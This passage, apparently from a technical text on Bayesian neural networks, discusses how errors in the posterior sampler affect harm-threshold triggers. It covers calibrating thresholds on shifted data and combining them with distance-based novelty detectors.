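Some of those alarms will be false. In the example with three hypotheses, suppose the sampler gives 1% of the weight to the hypothesis that predicts a 0.9 probability of harm. The average probability of harm is then 0.019, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the trigger allows the action. If the user allows for the odds to be wrong by a factor of more than about 4.7, the trigger blocks it. The table shows the consequences, with a loss of 1 for blocking the action and 20 for harm.

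| True share of the third hypothesis | Average harm | Expected cost of allowing | Benefit of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the report is right) | 0.019 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 5% | 0.0545 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.277 | 5.54 | 4.54 |

If the only possible error is that the true share is 5%, blocking is worthwhile only when the user thinks this is at least 87% likely. If the true share could be 30%, a 12% chance is enough. A wide range of mode weights is therefore a good choice when the sampler could be badly wrong, but it blocks many safe actions when the errors are small.

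A user who can assign probabilities to the possible errors doesn't need the range for an average-harm trigger. The average harm changes in proportion to the share, so the expected share is enough. The range is for users who have no basis for such probabilities.

Runs that start in different known modes can suggest how wide the range of mode weights should be. For the chain that switches between two equal modes, runs of 1,000 steps would suggest a range from 28% to 72%. If the runs never switch modes, the range is 0% to 100%, and the average-harm trigger becomes a worst-case trigger over the modes found.

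### Setting the threshold on shifted data

The user can also keep the mode weights and adjust the threshold. This requires a set of inputs that differ from the training data and should set off the trigger, such as photographs with unusual backgrounds that the system misclassifies. Suppose the user collects 199 of them and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new input drawn from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold.

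This guarantee holds whatever the mode weights are, because it depends only on how the new score ranks among the old ones. If the sampler's errors halve every score, the threshold halves too. The errors lead to false alarms, which the user can measure by counting how many familiar inputs score above the threshold.

Lowering the threshold can help only if the samples contain the disagreement it is meant to detect. With a weight of 0.87 for the background mode, a threshold of 0.2 nats would flag the photograph of the cow on the beach. If the shape mode is missing from the samples, that photograph's score is close to zero, and a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag a large share of the familiar photographs.

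The 5% limit also applies only to the kinds of shift that the user collected. Leaving one kind out of the calibration data and testing on it would give a more realistic estimate for kinds the user did not collect.

### Detecting novelty without the posterior

A separate detector can measure how far an input lies from the training data. Liang and colleagues, who favour Bayesian methods, write that this is arguably the only reliable way to detect inputs from outside the training domain. A common version represents each image by the outputs of a network's last hidden layer and measures the distance to the nearest training image. The detector needs one trained network and no mode weights, so a missing mode doesn't directly affect it.

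The advantage of a distance-based detector varies with the kind of novelty. In the comparison with the HMC reference run, the distance-based method was much better than HMC at detecting house numbers, but only slightly better at detecting photographs from unfamiliar classes. Such a detector may also flag an unusual photograph that every plausible network classifies correctly.

The system can fire when either the detector or the disagreement trigger does. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate is at most 10%. If each misses 30% of dangerous inputs and the misses are independent, the combination misses 9%. But the misses may well coincide. If the detector uses image features from a network that recognises cows by their background, a cow on a beach will have features close to those of the camels in the training data, so the detector can miss it.
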